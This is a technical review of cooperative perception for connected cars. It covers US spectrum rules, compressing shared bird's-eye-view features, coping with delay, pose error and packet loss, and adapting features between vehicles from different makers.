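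According to *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order*, a guide from 5GAA, an industry association for cellular vehicle radio, carmakers and their suppliers are deploying LTE sidelink in only the upper 20 MHz of that spectrum, and a car would need a second radio to use the other 10 MHz. 5GAA considers the direct 5G sidelink "not applicable in North America", partly because there is no spare spectrum for it. The 12 Mbit/s estimate is therefore closer than any 5G figure to what a US car could share over the next few years.

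The FCC's guidance to licence holders, *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025), lets the older DSRC roadside units run until 14 December 2026, when the agency will delete them from all licences. As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign of an extension. Wiley's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)*, a law firm's calendar of FCC business, lists nothing about the band among its key deadlines or on the agenda for the commission's 17 December meeting. This is weak evidence against an extension, because FCC staff can waive a deadline without a meeting, as they did in the 2025 guidance when they reinstated licences that had lapsed in 2022 over a missed notification. Few operators are affected either way, since the FCC counted 124 active licensees in early 2025 and described DSRC deployment as extremely sparse.

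Boban and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no market has V2X on a massive scale. They expect 6G to make large transmissions more feasible, but say sharing raw sensor data is practically infeasible for now.

### Sending only some of the cells

Most cells of a bird's-eye-view grid contain empty road, so a collaborator can leave them out of its message. Where2comm selects cells by the detection network's confidence, between 0 and 1, that they hold an object. After the first message, the ego vehicle can send back a request map, which is one minus its own confidence in each cell. The collaborator then selects only the cells where both its own confidence and the request value are high.

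*HydraCollab* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates message size the same way as Where2comm, by multiplying the number of selected cells by the number of channels and by four bytes. A car 4 m long and 2 m wide covers 32 half-metre cells, so ten cars cover 320. With 64 channels, the message is 82 kB, about 200 times less than the full map but still 13 times more than the 6 kB budget.

This count omits the confidence maps, which Chen and colleagues put at less than 1% of the sensor features. The maps are small enough to ignore compared with a full feature map, but not compared with 320 selected cells, because a map of 65,536 cells at four bytes each takes 262 kB, more than the features themselves. Any real system would have to shrink the map. Storing one yes-or-no bit per cell would reduce it to 8 kB, and ordinary compression of a nearly empty grid could bring this down to a few hundred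 bytes.

HydraCollab also changes the rule for choosing cells. Where both vehicles are confident that there is an object, they exchange features. Where only the collaborator is confident, it sends its finished detection, which takes a few dozen bytes. If a van hid a pedestrian from the ego vehicle, the collaborator would therefore send a box, and the ego vehicle could at least tell which detection came from another vehicle. With Where2comm's request map, the collaborator would instead send features for the pedestrian, in exactly the cells where the ego vehicle has the least evidence of its own.

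On V2X-R, a simulated data set with lidar and radar, HydraCollab sent 41% as much data as Where2comm and scored slightly higher, with an AP of 0.827 against 0.820 at IoU 0.7. On V2X-Radar, recorded on real roads, it sent 26% as much. CoBEVT had the highest score on V2X-R, 0.868, but sent about 22 times as much data as HydraCollab, so aggressive selection reduced accuracy somewhat there. HydraCollab and Where2comm's request step both depend on what one receiver has seen, so their messages are one-to-one. Chen and colleagues measure data volume but do not model a radio channel.

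### Replacing numbers with codebook entries

After selection, each remaining cell holds 64 numbers of 32 bits, or 2,048 bits. A codebook, which is a table of typical feature vectors learned in training and stored on both vehicles, reduces this. For each cell, the collaborator finds the entry closest to its own vector and sends that entry's index, and the ego vehicle looks up the vector. With 64 entries, the index takes 6 bits. The 320 cells from the example then take 240 bytes, plus 640 bytes if each cell's position takes 16 bits. CodeFilling, a method from 2024, combines such a codebook with a selection rule that keeps collaborators from sending the same information.

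A table of 64 entries can represent only 64 kinds of cell, and the small differences that fix the exact edge of a box are lost first. A larger table would take longer to search and is harder to train. *CoDS* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the vector into four pieces and gives each piece its own table of 64 entries. Before the split, a learned matrix mixes the channels so that the pieces depend less on one another. Each cell then takes four 6-bit numbers, or 24 bits, which allow 64⁴ (16.8 million) combinations, although the vehicles store only 256 short vectors. Sending the ten cars would take 960 bytes, or 1.6 kB with positions.

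CoDS shortens the vectors before looking them up in the tables. Four small networks in a row each halve the number of channels, for a 16-fold reduction. In tests on the simulated OPV2V data, with only one cell in 330 selected, Gan and colleagues found that this reduction lowered AP at IoU 0.7 from 0.761 to 0.753 and left AP at IoU 0.5 unchanged. The tests were run as if every number arrived intact, and they did not include the codebook step.

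Another way to get more from small tables is to use them in sequence. Suppose a vector is (0.9, 0.3) and the closest entry in the first table is (1.0, 0). The remainder is (−0.1, 0.3), and the closest entry to it in the second table is (0, 0.3). The sender transmits the two entry numbers, and the receiver adds the entries to get (1.0, 0.3). *DinoLink* (Zhu, Que and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to camera images. The DINOv2 image network turns each small patch of the picture into a vector called a token. The car keeps the tokens with the highest attention weights in the network and sends their entry numbers and positions to a server, which detects the objects.

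DinoLink compressed its tokens from 2.92 bits per pixel to 0.021, a 139-fold reduction. This lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 32.8%, measured as AP averaged over object classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Sending only half of the tokens halved the data again and lowered accuracy to 28.7%. An ordinary WebP image scored 38.1% at 0.452 bits per pixel, so a system that can send 22 times as much data as the full set of compressed tokens loses almost no accuracy by sending an image instead.

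Zhu and colleagues also drove a car with a roof camera and sent 1,520 frames to a nearby computer over a local network. They report about 0.26 kB per frame, but their stated 0.005 bits per pixel works out to roughly 3 kB at that camera's resolution. They scored each method by how well its detections matched those from uncompressed images. Even WebP at its highest quality reached an AP of only 0.190, against DinoLink's 0.187. Because near-perfect images scored so low, the test can hardly rank the methods. DinoLink also involves only one vehicle and a server, so its results provide evidence about compressing camera features but little about merging them between cars.

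### Coding against what the receiver already sees

Two cars at the same junction see much of the same street, so part of any message repeats what the ego vehicle has already computed. The collaborator can leave out that part even without knowing what the ego vehicle has seen. Suppose a cell can be one of four equally likely types, A, B, C or D, so that naming the type takes two bits. If the ego vehicle's sensors have already narrowed the type down to either A or B, or to C or D, the collaborator can send just one bit without knowing which pair it is. It sends 0 for A or C and 1 for B or D. If the ego vehicle knows that the cell is A or B and receives a 1, the cell is B.

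Information theorists proved in the 1970s that this works in general. If $X$ is the collaborator's data and $Y$ the ego vehicle's, the collaborator needs to send only

$$H(X\mid Y) = H(X) - I(X;Y)$$

bits on average, where $H(X)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $X$ alone and $I(X;Y)$ is the information the two share. In the example, this is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

V2X-DSC approximates the idea with trained networks. The collaborator drops cells that score low for relevance, passes the rest through a small encoder and replaces each resulting vector with the number of an entry in a 64-entry codebook. It compresses these numbers with an entropy coder, which gives common entries shorter codes. The ego vehicle recovers the numbers exactly, runs its own feature map through a second small network, and feeds the numbers and that network's output into a decoder that rebuilds the collaborator's map.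 Because the encoder never uses the ego vehicle's data, one broadcast could serve every receiver, as long as the collaborator encodes in its own coordinates.

Zeng and colleagues compared V2X-DSC with CodeFilling and with methods that send full maps. The next table gives the message size and the AP at IoU 0.7. The last column shows how many cars could broadcast V2X-DSC messages ten times a second in a 10 Mbit/s channel with no overhead.

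| Data set | Best full-map result | CodeFilling | V2X-DSC | Cars per 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR-V2X (road) | 8.0 MB, 0.583 | 28 kB, 0.592 | 10 kB, 0.603 | 12 |
| OPV2V (simulated) | 16.0 MB, 0.917 | 61 kB, 0.911 | 27 kB, 0.932 | 4 |
| V2X-Real (road) | 8.6 MB, 0.245 | 29 kB, 0.255 | 18 kB, 0.291 | 6 |

The full-map results in the table are all for Where2comm. Zeng and colleagues list it at the size of the whole map, so the comparison doesn't show how much data its cell selection saves. V2X-DSC shrinks the map by a factor of roughly 500 to 800, but all its messages are still too large for the 6 kB budget for 20 cars, and much larger than the 0.9 kB in the worked example. A 16 MB map is the same size as the 256 by 256 grid at the start of this section. Sending one 6-bit number for every cell of that grid would take 49 kB, so on OPV2V pruning and entropy coding together removed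 less than half of that. The trained network evidently keeps far more than the cells under the cars.

When Zeng and colleagues added their codec to F-Cooper on DAIR-V2X, AP at IoU 0.7 rose from 0.388 to 0.586 even though the message shrank from 8 MB to 16 kB. They suggest that the codebook filters out noise peculiar to each sender and that the ego vehicle's own features help to correct errors. But the codec also adds trained layers in both vehicles, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of compression. Compression to tens of kilobytes seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, on these data sets, but it is unclear whether it improves accuracy.

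The theory also implies that the saving shrinks where the two cars' features have less in common, which an average over all objects can hide. For the cells of the pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, $I(X;Y)$ is close to zero, so the collaborator has to send nearly the full description. A decoder trained to fill gaps from the ego vehicle's features has only the ego vehicle's mistaken "empty" values to draw on there. Zeng and colleagues report no separate score for objects that the ego vehicle could not detect alone. They tested delays and pose errors, but not lost packets.

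### Compressed data on a noisy channel

Compression makes each bit error more harmful. If noise flips one bit of a codebook number, the ego vehicle looks up the wrong entry and may mistake a piece of empty road for the corner of a car. Digital radios add redundant bits so the receiver can repair these errors. This works almost perfectly until the noise passes a threshold, then fails abruptly, which is called the cliff effect. Some earlier research avoided this by mapping feature values directly onto the strength of the radio signal, so that noise degrades the features gradually, but standard vehicle radios can't transmit that way.

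CoDS keeps the digital radio and tries to limit the harm when the link fails. When the signal is poor, its transmitter chooses a slower, more robust setting from a set modelled on 802.11bd. CoDS also numbers the codebook entries so that those whose numbers differ by one bit are similar vectors, which limits the damage from a single flipped bit. In the ego vehicle, a small network turns the radio decoder's estimates of each bit's reliability into a confidence for each cell. It discards cells that fall below a threshold, on the reasoning that a wrong feature harms detection more than a missing one.

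In simulations with strong fading and a signal ten times weaker than the noise, discarding doubtful cells raised AP at IoU 0.7 by 24.6% compared with keeping them. Accuracy then came close to that of the ego vehicle on its own, which is reasonable when almost nothing gets through. With a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, the gain from discarding doubtful cells was 1.3%. At that same signal strength, over a channel with noise but no fading, CoDS scored about 4% higher at IoU 0.5 than the two analogue methods it was compared with. In a separate test, the better of those two methods overtook CoDS when Gan and colleagues allowed much longer transmissions, because CoDS's fixed codebook can't use the extra capacity to send finer detail.

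Of the methods in this section, only CoDS was tested with a simulated noisy radio signal. That simulation had a single collaborator using the channel, so it did not include the transmission collisions that 20 cars at a junction would cause.

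## What happens when shared data are late, lost or misplaced?

A shared message describes the street as it was when the sender's lidar scanned it. The receiving vehicle merges the message with a newer scan of its own, using slightly inaccurate estimates of the two vehicles' positions and headings. Part of the message may also be missing. The delay and the inaccurate estimates put features in the wrong cells of the feature map, and missing data leave cells empty.

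### Where the time goes

A lidar running at 10 frames a second takes 100 ms per turn, so the points in a frame are 50 ms old on average when the turn ends. The sender then encodes the frame, waits for free slots on the channel and transmits. The ego vehicle holds the message until its next fusion step, up to 100 ms later, then merges and decodes it.

Researchers have timed several of these stages, though on different hardware. *Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) timed the encoding on a data-centre graphics processor. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured transmission between three cars and a roadside unit over LTE sidelink radios. *CoAnchor* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) timed the computation per frame for its own method and two others.

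| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 50 ms on average | calculated for 10 frames a second |
| Encoding | 18 ms | Yang and colleagues |
| Queueing and transmission, 59.5 kB from one sender | 298 ms | Wu and colleagues |
| The same from three senders | 893 ms | Wu and colleagues |
| Waiting for the next fusion step | 50 ms on average | calculated for 10 frames a second |
| Fusion and detection | 52 to 122 ms | Li and colleagues |

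With one sender and the fastest fusion method, the total is about 470 ms, most of it from the radio link. Wu and colleagues cut the 59.5 kB message into 29 packets and passed one to the radio every millisecond, so an empty channel could have carried it in about 29 ms. It took ten times as long, presumably because of competing traffic and repeated transmissions. The resulting rate was 1.6 Mbit/s, far below the 12 Mbit/s estimated earlier for a 20 MHz channel. The message came from CoSDH, which sent the least data of the six methods they tested. V2X-ViT's feature maps from three collaborators took almost 10 seconds.

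Smaller messages help only up to a point. At 1.6 Mbit/s, a 6 kB message takes 30 ms, but the total is still about 200 ms. *Latency-Aware Digital Twin-Assisted Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) turns this around and calculates how long the upload to a server may take:

$$T_{\text{upload}} = T_{\text{max}} - T_{\text{encode}} - T_{\text{fuse}} - T_{\text{download}}.$$

Data sent between two cars has no download step. If the limit is 100 ms, and encoding takes 18 ms and fusion 52 ms, 30 ms remain for radio transmission, which is enough to send 6 kB at the measured rate. This estimate leaves out the time spent scanning and waiting.

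Sharing object lists takes time too. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives 198.9 ms for running a detector on the car and broadcasting its results to moving vehicles over ITS-G5, Europe's Wi-Fi-based vehicle radio. Song and colleagues report a shorter delay, averaging 93 ms end to end for up to six vehicles, for a system in which vehicles upload raw data to a nearby server.

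The total age of the shared data determines how much time is left to brake. For merging the two vehicles' data, the time between their scans matters more, because the ego vehicle's own scan also ages while its computer works.

### How far a late or misplaced box is from the truth

Suppose a car of length $L$ crosses the ego vehicle's path and has moved a distance $d$ since the collaborator scanned it. The old box and the true one have the same width, so the width cancels out of the overlap:

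$$\text{IoU} = \frac{L-d}{L+d}.$$

At 14 m/s, a car 4.5 m long moves 1.4 m in 100 ms, so the IoU between its old and current boxes is 3.1/5.9, or about 0.53. After 200 ms, the car has moved 2.8 m and the IoU is 0.23. The IoU falls below the 0.7 threshold after 57 ms and the 0.5 threshold after 107 ms. After 321 ms, the boxes no longer overlap. A pedestrian moves more slowly but is also smaller. For one who is half a metre deep and walks at 1.5 m/s, the IoU after 100 ms is 0.54, almost the same as for the car.

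Detection accuracy fell in tests where shared data arrived late. Yang and colleagues replayed the CooperScene recordings with CoSDH messages delayed by eight frames (893 ms). Average precision (AP) for three-dimensional boxes, at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.7, fell from 0.238 to 0.170. On a separate set of recordings, AP fell by 0.071 with eight frames of delay, and 0.038 of that loss occurred with a delay of just one frame. When Wu and colleagues applied the measured delays to all their methods, with three collaborators, AP at IoU 0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.61 for CoSDH, from 0.74 to 0.52 for V2X-ViT and from 0.75 to 0.23 for V2VNet. Single cars with two standard detectors scored between 0.18 and 0.24.

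These averages understate the effect on moving traffic, because 72% of the boxes in the recordings that Yang and colleagues scored belong to almost stationary objects. An old map is still correct for a parked car, but it can make the detector miss a moving car at its true position and report a "ghost" at its old one. This happened in one example with a car that had moved 5.6 m in 0.8 s. With the eight-frame delay, the system reported 9,899 false objects within 2 m of places that vehicles had left in the previous 1.7 seconds, compared with 467 without delay.

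Pose errors also displace stationary objects. At 50 m from the sender, a heading error of 0.6 degrees shifts them by $50\sin 0.6^\circ \approx 0.52$ m. The IoU is still 0.79 if the shift is along the length of the 4.5 m car, but drops to 0.59 if it is across a width of 2 m, as for a car seen head-on. The shift from a heading error grows with distance, unlike the shift from an error in reported position, which is the same at every distance.

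The ego vehicle's own heading error adds to the displacement. The motion sensor in CooperScene has a specified heading error of 0.5 degrees. Two independent errors of that size produce a typical displacement of 0.62 m for an object 50 m from both vehicles. Wu and colleagues reduced the misalignment to about 0.2 m in most frames by matching the lidar scans afterwards, using whole recordings. A moving car would have to correct the alignment live, without the other car's raw points.

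### Moving old features to where they should be now

The ego vehicle can use the two cars' poses to correct for their movement. It has to estimate the movement of other road users, and methods differ in what they assume about that movement.

V2X-ViT adds a learned encoding of the message's age to the features, so its attention layers can treat old features differently from fresh ones. Each message contains only one frame, which does not show how fast anything is moving, so the network can do little more than apply what it learned about typical traffic in training. It depends on real delays and speeds being similar to those in the training data.

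SyncNet, also from 2022, uses several past frames. According to a 2024 survey by Yazgan and colleagues, its recurrent network processes these frames in order, keeps a memory of them, and predicts the collaborator's current features and the attention weights for merging them. The prediction assumes that the earlier frames arrived and that the movement in them continues.

FFNet (2023) sends the feature map $F$ together with an estimate of how fast each number in it is changing, $F'$. The ego vehicle then extrapolates over the delay $\tau$ in a straight line:

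$$\hat F(t+\tau) = F(t) + \tau F'(t).$$

If a cell's "object" value rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in 100 ms as a car drives into it, and the network extrapolates at that rate, it predicts 1.0 after another 100 ms and 1.4 after 200 ms. The value should instead level off once the car covers the cell. The trained network can reduce this error, but the extrapolation is still linear.

CoBEVFlow, from the same year, moves features across the grid instead. It matches the regions around detected objects between frames, estimates how each object has moved, and shifts its features to compensate for the delay. With cells 0.4 m wide, the crossing car's features must move 3.5 cells for every 100 ms of delay. This works only if the detector finds the car in successive frames and the software matches those detections correctly.

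*DATA* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides the prediction between the two vehicles. The collaborator compares its last two frames, estimates a motion field (a displacement for each cell) and uses it to predict its features one frame ahead. It sends the prediction with its latest map and the motion information. The ego vehicle estimates a second motion field from these, scales the correction to the actual delay and warps the features again. The method also trains the encoder to produce similar features from different lidars, using the areas that both vehicles observe.

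On the road data set DAIR-V2X, with a delay of 300 ms, average precision (AP) at IoU 0.5 was 0.717 without the time correction, 0.768 with the collaborator's stage alone and 0.778 with both stages, so the collaborator's stage supplied most of the gain. With a delay of 500 ms, AP was 0.756 for DATA and 0.722 for FFNet, down from 0.799 and 0.772 without delay.

All of these methods need to know how old a message is, which requires synchronized clocks. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) notes that SyncNet and CoBEVFlow assume this synchronization. Wu and colleagues put the timing error between vehicles at 30 to 50 ms in three widely used road data sets, including DAIR-V2X and V2V4Real. An object moving at 14 m/s travels 0.7 m in 50 ms, and motion compensation cannot correct for this because the error does not show up in the timestamps. CooperScene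 avoids most of this error by setting every vehicle's clock from satellite signals.

#### Recent results

Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026), in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*, compared several methods under the same conditions. Their own method warps the old map only for the vehicles' movement, which gives a baseline $B$, and then adds a correction $\delta F$ that a recurrent network computes from four stored frames:

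$$\hat F = B + G\odot\delta F.$$

The gate $G$, between 0 and 1 for each cell, limits the correction mostly to the areas around detected objects. If the correction is small or wrong, much of the original map remains. The comparison also includes two methods newer than CoBEVFlow. CoDynTrust extrapolates the boxes of detected objects and suppresses regions where the result looks unreliable, and LRCP builds the delay into its attention step. The table gives AP at IoU 0.7 with irregular delays that average 300 and 500 ms.

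| Method | DAIR-V2X (road): 0 / 300 / 500 ms | OPV2V (simulated): 0 / 300 / 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Where2comm, no time correction | not tested | 0.786 / 0.664 / 0.639 |
| Where2comm with SyncNet | 0.688 / 0.606 / 0.603 | 0.786 / 0.706 / 0.691 |
| CoBEVFlow | 0.660 / 0.597 / 0.586 | 0.783 / 0.740 / 0.732 |
| CoDynTrust | 0.668 / 0.586 / 0.582 | 0.819 / 0.795 / 0.783 |
| LRCP | 0.669 / 0.639 / 0.611 | not tested |
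| Temporal Residual Bottleneck | 0.664 / 0.640 / 0.635 | 0.835 / 0.818 / 0.799 |

In simulation, every correction helps, but the results on road data are less favourable. At 300 ms, a baseline that warped the old map to correct for the vehicles' own movement, but not for traffic, scored 0.622, higher than SyncNet, CoBEVFlow or CoDynTrust. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the baseline is a stripped-down version of the team's own network and the published scores for the three methods are higher, at 0.625 to 0.643. Even with those scores, two of the three barely beat the baseline.

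A further test partly explains this. Giving the network the exact correction, computed from the collaborator's current features, raised AP at 300 ms from 0.622 to 0.660. Moving features along paths taken from human-made labels gave 0.645, and using paths estimated by a detector gave 0.631. Knowing how objects move therefore helps, but most of the gain is lost when a detector has to estimate the movement.

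The delays in these tests are also optimistically short for the amount of data. Temporal Residual Bottleneck sends 1.01 MB per frame, which would take about five seconds to transmit at the rate Wu and colleagues measured.

### Letting the sender check the prediction

Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict how a collaborator's features had moved. Its predictions had roughly half the error of the old features, but AP fell by 0.067 when the ego vehicle used the predictions everywhere. Predictions can be more accurate on average and still be badly wrong in the few cells that determine where a box goes.

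The ego vehicle can't tell which predictions are accurate, but the sender can, because it has the current features. In Yang and colleagues' method, Mirror-JEPA, the sender keeps an exact copy of the feature map that the ego vehicle stores for it, and both run the same prediction network on that map. The sender compares the results with its latest scan and chooses one of four actions for each cell: keep the old features, clear them, use the prediction, or replace them with fresh ones. Using the prediction takes about one byte per cell, while sending fresh features takes at least twelve. The sender transmits a full message every tenth frame.

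On the same recordings, this method reached an AP of 0.219, compared with 0.170 for late full messages and 0.238 for messages without delay. It also cut the number of ghosts from 9,899 to 664. Prediction contributed little, since a version that only kept, cleared or replaced cells scored 0.2187 against 0.2190 for the full method. Sending the right cells on time mattered more. In a related test, a small extra message with the cells that had changed most recovered 82% of the accuracy lost to delay. Choosing cells by detection confidence, as Where2comm does, recovered 4%, because a parked car that the detector is sure about is already correct in the old map.

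To keep its copy exact, the sender must know which of its messages arrived, but LTE sidelink broadcasts return no confirmation. Yang and colleagues did not test the full method with lost packets. The sender also needs a separate copy and separate messages for each receiver. Their program for choosing cells takes 126 ms per link, longer than a frame lasts, though they expect a better implementation to avoid most of that. Their message sizes include only the selected cells, but CoSDH's decoder also needs the surrounding cells. Including those would make the extra message in the related test about six times larger, too large to arrive within one frame.

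### Correcting poses with objects that both cars detect

If two cars detect the same parked van but disagree about its position, the difference contains information about their pose errors. With several such objects, software can look for the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that best bring the sender's positions $p_k$ onto the ego vehicle's positions $q_k$:

$$\min_{R,\,t}\ \sum_k w_k\,\lVert R\,p_k + t - q_k\rVert^2,$$

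where $w_k$ is the weight given to object $k$. CoAlign solves a more general form of this problem, in which all vehicles and all detected objects are linked in one network of relative positions. It needs no exact poses for training. It does assume that the cars detect enough of the same objects, place them accurately and match them correctly.

One wrong match between objects can shift the whole map. Suppose the reported pose is perfect and the cars have three objects in common. Two agree exactly, but the software pairs the third with a different car 3 m away. With equal weights and no rotation, the best shift is the average of 0, 0 and 3 m, so the map moves by 1 m. Li and colleagues found this kind of failure in practice. On V2V4Real with a 100 ms delay, TraF-Align scored an AP of 0.508 at IoU 0.7. Adding CoAlign in front of it lowered the score to 0.439, even though the team had added no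 pose error. With random pose errors (standard deviations of 0.6 m and 0.6 degrees), the combination scored 0.374, less than the ego vehicle alone at 0.406.

CoAnchor, their alternative, also matches objects but uses their motion. It estimates where the collaborator's objects are now and compares those positions with the ego vehicle's current detections. Its next pose estimate gives less weight to pairs that disagree now or disagreed in the previous few frames. With a 200 ms delay and the same pose errors, CoAnchor scored 0.441 at IoU 0.7, compared with 0.377 for the CoAlign and TraF-Align combination and 0.404 for the car alone using CoAnchor's detector. Without the delay and pose errors, CoAnchor scored 0.506, so they removed nearly two thirds of the benefit of sharing, even with the correction.

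Simulated tests may provide little evidence about the value of such corrections. In *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026), AP fell from 0.90 to 0.85 as random position errors grew to 0.6 m, and an explicit pose correction recovered only about 0.01. The paper attributes this small gain to the simulated roadside unit's exact pose, which the fusion network already uses implicitly as a reference.

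Most tests draw a new random error from a bell curve for each pose, which Song and colleagues criticise as unrealistic. *V2VLoc* (2025) compared such noise with errors from an actual lidar positioning system, and detection accuracy differed because real errors depend on the surroundings. A car that positions itself 0.6 m too far left along a whole street would make the same error in every frame, so averaging over frames would not reveal it. *RSSA* (2026) uses the positioning system's own estimate of its pose uncertainty. Accuracy fell slightly when that estimate was wrong by up to half, and more clearly when the errors included more large outliers than those used in training.

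### Filling gaps after lost packets

The CoSDH message is complete only if all 29 of its packets arrive. If each packet is lost independently with probability $p$ and the radio does not resend it, the chance of a complete message is $(1-p)^{29}$. That is 75% at a loss rate of 1%, 23% at 5% and 0.2% at 20%. A receiver that discarded incomplete messages would therefore lose most messages at a packet loss rate of 5%.

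Song and colleagues describe three ways to make up for missing or damaged data using the data that did arrive. The simplest extrapolates from earlier packets. A recovery network from 2023 rebuilds damaged features by filtering the received map, which relies on enough values in the message being intact. A later method, V2X-INCOP, predicts missing features from earlier messages, so the link must have been working shortly before.

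Tests of recent methods suggest that moderate losses are tolerable on average. In the 2026 comparison by Yazgan and colleagues, removing blocks of cells from the collaborator's map lowered AP at IoU 0.7 from 0.664 to 0.652 without delay, and from 0.635 to 0.621 with a 500 ms delay. They describe this as a stress test, which does not reproduce a real radio channel. When Yang and colleagues dropped 20% of packets in their test with small extra messages, the share of lost accuracy that these messages recovered fell from about 80% to between 62% and 65%. According to *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), packet loss and unsynchronised clocks can also change which method performs best, so a ranking from ideal conditions may not hold on the road.

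### When there is nothing to correct with

Braking causes only small errors in motion prediction when the delay is short. CoAnchor assumes that each object keeps its speed. If a car brakes at $a$ from the moment of the last scan, its predicted position after a delay $\tau$ is too far ahead by $\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2$. At 6 m/s², that is 0.27 m after 300 ms, and the IoU for a 4.5 m car is still 0.89. After 893 ms, the error is 2.4 m and the IoU is 0.31. A following car would then overestimate the gap to the car ahead, and would overestimate that car's speed by more than 5 m/s. Li and colleagues acknowledge that constant speed is a weak assumption for long delays and abrupt movements, and they report no separate results for braking traffic.

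Pedestrians are harder to predict. If a child is standing still in the last frame and then runs at 3 m/s, she is 0.9 m from her predicted position after 300 ms, so her predicted and actual bounding boxes no longer overlap. Earlier frames would not improve the prediction, because she had not started moving.

Pose correction fails when the cars detect no objects in common, for instance when a large truck separates them. CoAnchor stops refining the pose when fewer than three reliable matches remain, and the ego vehicle keeps the last estimate. Even with enough matches, the correction can be checked only on objects that both cars detect. CoAnchor keeps objects that only the collaborator has detected, such as the pedestrian behind the van, and moves them at constant speed, but it has no observations from the ego vehicle to correct them.

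After a long outage, the only option left is to ignore the old data. *VeriFuse* (2026), a system that uses a vision-language model to settle conflicts between the vehicles' detections, rejects shared data older than 300 ms. In its tests, the car alone scored an average precision (AP) of 0.612 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. With a 300 ms delay, the full system scored 0.622, but a faster version scored 0.598, worse than no sharing, so the 300 ms limit was too long for that version. At 500 ms, both had dropped the shared data and returned to 0.612. In the same tests, a 300 ms delay reduced AP by 18% for V2X-ViT and by 20% for merging object lists. An age limit protects the car from such losses, but once it takes effect, the car can no longer detect objects that only other vehicles can see, such as a pedestrian behind a van.

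## Should cars share features or lists of detected objects?

The corrections for delay, pose error and packet loss work only if the ego vehicle's network can use the features it receives. In most tests so far it could, because researchers installed the same trained network in every vehicle. Cars on real roads come from different makers and carry different sensors and software. Engineers therefore have to make the cars' features compatible or have the cars send something that doesn't require matching networks, such as a list of detected objects.

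### Why a feature map needs a matching network

Nothing fixes in advance which channel of a feature map stands for what. Suppose one car has encoder $E$ and decoder $D$. For any invertible matrix $A$, a second network could multiply each cell's features by $A$ at the end of its encoder and undo this at the start of its decoder. It would output the same objects,

$$(D A^{-1})(A\,E(x)) = D(E(x)),$$

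but its feature maps would contain different numbers. Which of these equivalent versions a network ends up with depends partly on the random values at the start of training.

Suppose $A$ swaps the channels in the earlier two-channel example. The oncoming car still detects the pedestrian behind the van, but its numbers for her cell are now (0.2, 1.0) instead of (1.0, 0.2). Taking the maximum with the ego vehicle's (0.2, 0.6) gives (0.2, 1.0), a stronger sign of empty road than the ego vehicle had before. Each car works correctly on its own, and the ego vehicle can't detect the mismatch from the message.

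A software update can cause the same problem between two cars of the same model. *PEARL* points out that networks with identical architectures have different weights if their makers train them on different data. Codebooks require an even closer match, because a car with a newer table would look up the wrong vector for every cell.

### A shared feature space

The best-known solution is HEAL, the starting point for several newer methods. In *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024) first train an encoder, a fusion network and a decoder together for a base group of identical cars. The fusion network works at three resolutions. At each one, a small layer estimates how likely each cell is to contain an object, and softmax turns the cars' estimates into weights.

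A maker that wants to join gets a frozen copy of the fusion network and decoder. It puts its own encoder in front and trains only that encoder, on recordings from its own cars, until the decoder outputs the right boxes. The encoder therefore has to produce features that resemble the base group's. The newcomer can keep its encoder and recordings secret, but the base group has to give its fusion network and decoder to every maker that joins.

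Lu and colleagues tested HEAL on OPV2V-H, an extension of OPV2V with more kinds of sensor. The ego vehicle had a 64-beam lidar, and the other types were a car with a 32-beam lidar and two kinds of camera car, each with a different network. At IoU 0.7, the ego vehicle alone reached an AP of 0.606. Merging object lists raised this to 0.685, and HEAL raised it to 0.813. Training all four types together with F-Cooper's maximum rule gave 0.494, worse than no sharing. HEAL took about three hours to train for each new type of car, while an older method that trains four types together took more than a day.

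HEAL creates two kinds of work beyond the initial training. The new encoder also feeds the car's own detector, so the maker must either test the whole perception system again or run a second encoder just for sharing. And if the base group improves its fusion network, every maker may have to retrain.

### Adapters and prompts

Newer methods leave the newcomer's encoder alone and convert its features afterwards. Maleki and Radha (2026), in *Faster-HEAL*, keep HEAL's base group but train only a small layer that matches the size of the feature map, the layer that estimates where objects are, and a "prompt". The prompt is a learned grid of numbers that the software adds to the newcomer's features:

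$$F'' = \text{aligner}(F) + P.$$

A full prompt for a map of 128 by 256 cells with 64 channels would have 2.1 million numbers. Faster-HEAL builds it from eight sets of short lists, with one list each for the channels, rows and columns, which takes 8 × (64 + 128 + 256) = 3,584 numbers. In total, each new type needs about 113,000 trained parameters, while HEAL needs between 1.1 and 15 million.

HeteroPROMPT (Maleki and Radha, 2026) multiplies the features by learned values as well as adding to them, both before and after resizing the map. It uses 64,000 parameters per type. With either method, the ego vehicle's maker can do the training but needs features from the newcomer's encoder and labels for the objects in each scene, so makers would have to exchange labelled samples but not their networks.

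The number of adapters can still become large. If each maker converts incoming features to its own format, $n$ networks need $n(n-1)$ adapters. Ten makers with three software versions each on the road would need 870, while a single shared format would need about 30 encoders or adapters. STAMP, a 2025 method, uses a shared format, and each maker trains one adapter into it and one out of it.

#### Choosing the right adapter

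The ego vehicle also has to know which adapter to apply. In Faster-HEAL, each car sends a type code that identifies its kind of sensor and encoder. Maleki and Radha acknowledge that accuracy may fall slightly if the sending car's weights differ from those used in training.

HeteroPROMPT compresses the received features and uses a small classifier to infer the type from them, so it needs no type code. With eight known types, the classifier was right more than 99.99% of the time. It could even distinguish three pairs of types that had the same network design but were used on different simulated data sets. This weakens the privacy argument for sharing features, because anyone with a similar classifier could work out a car's sensors and network from its messages.

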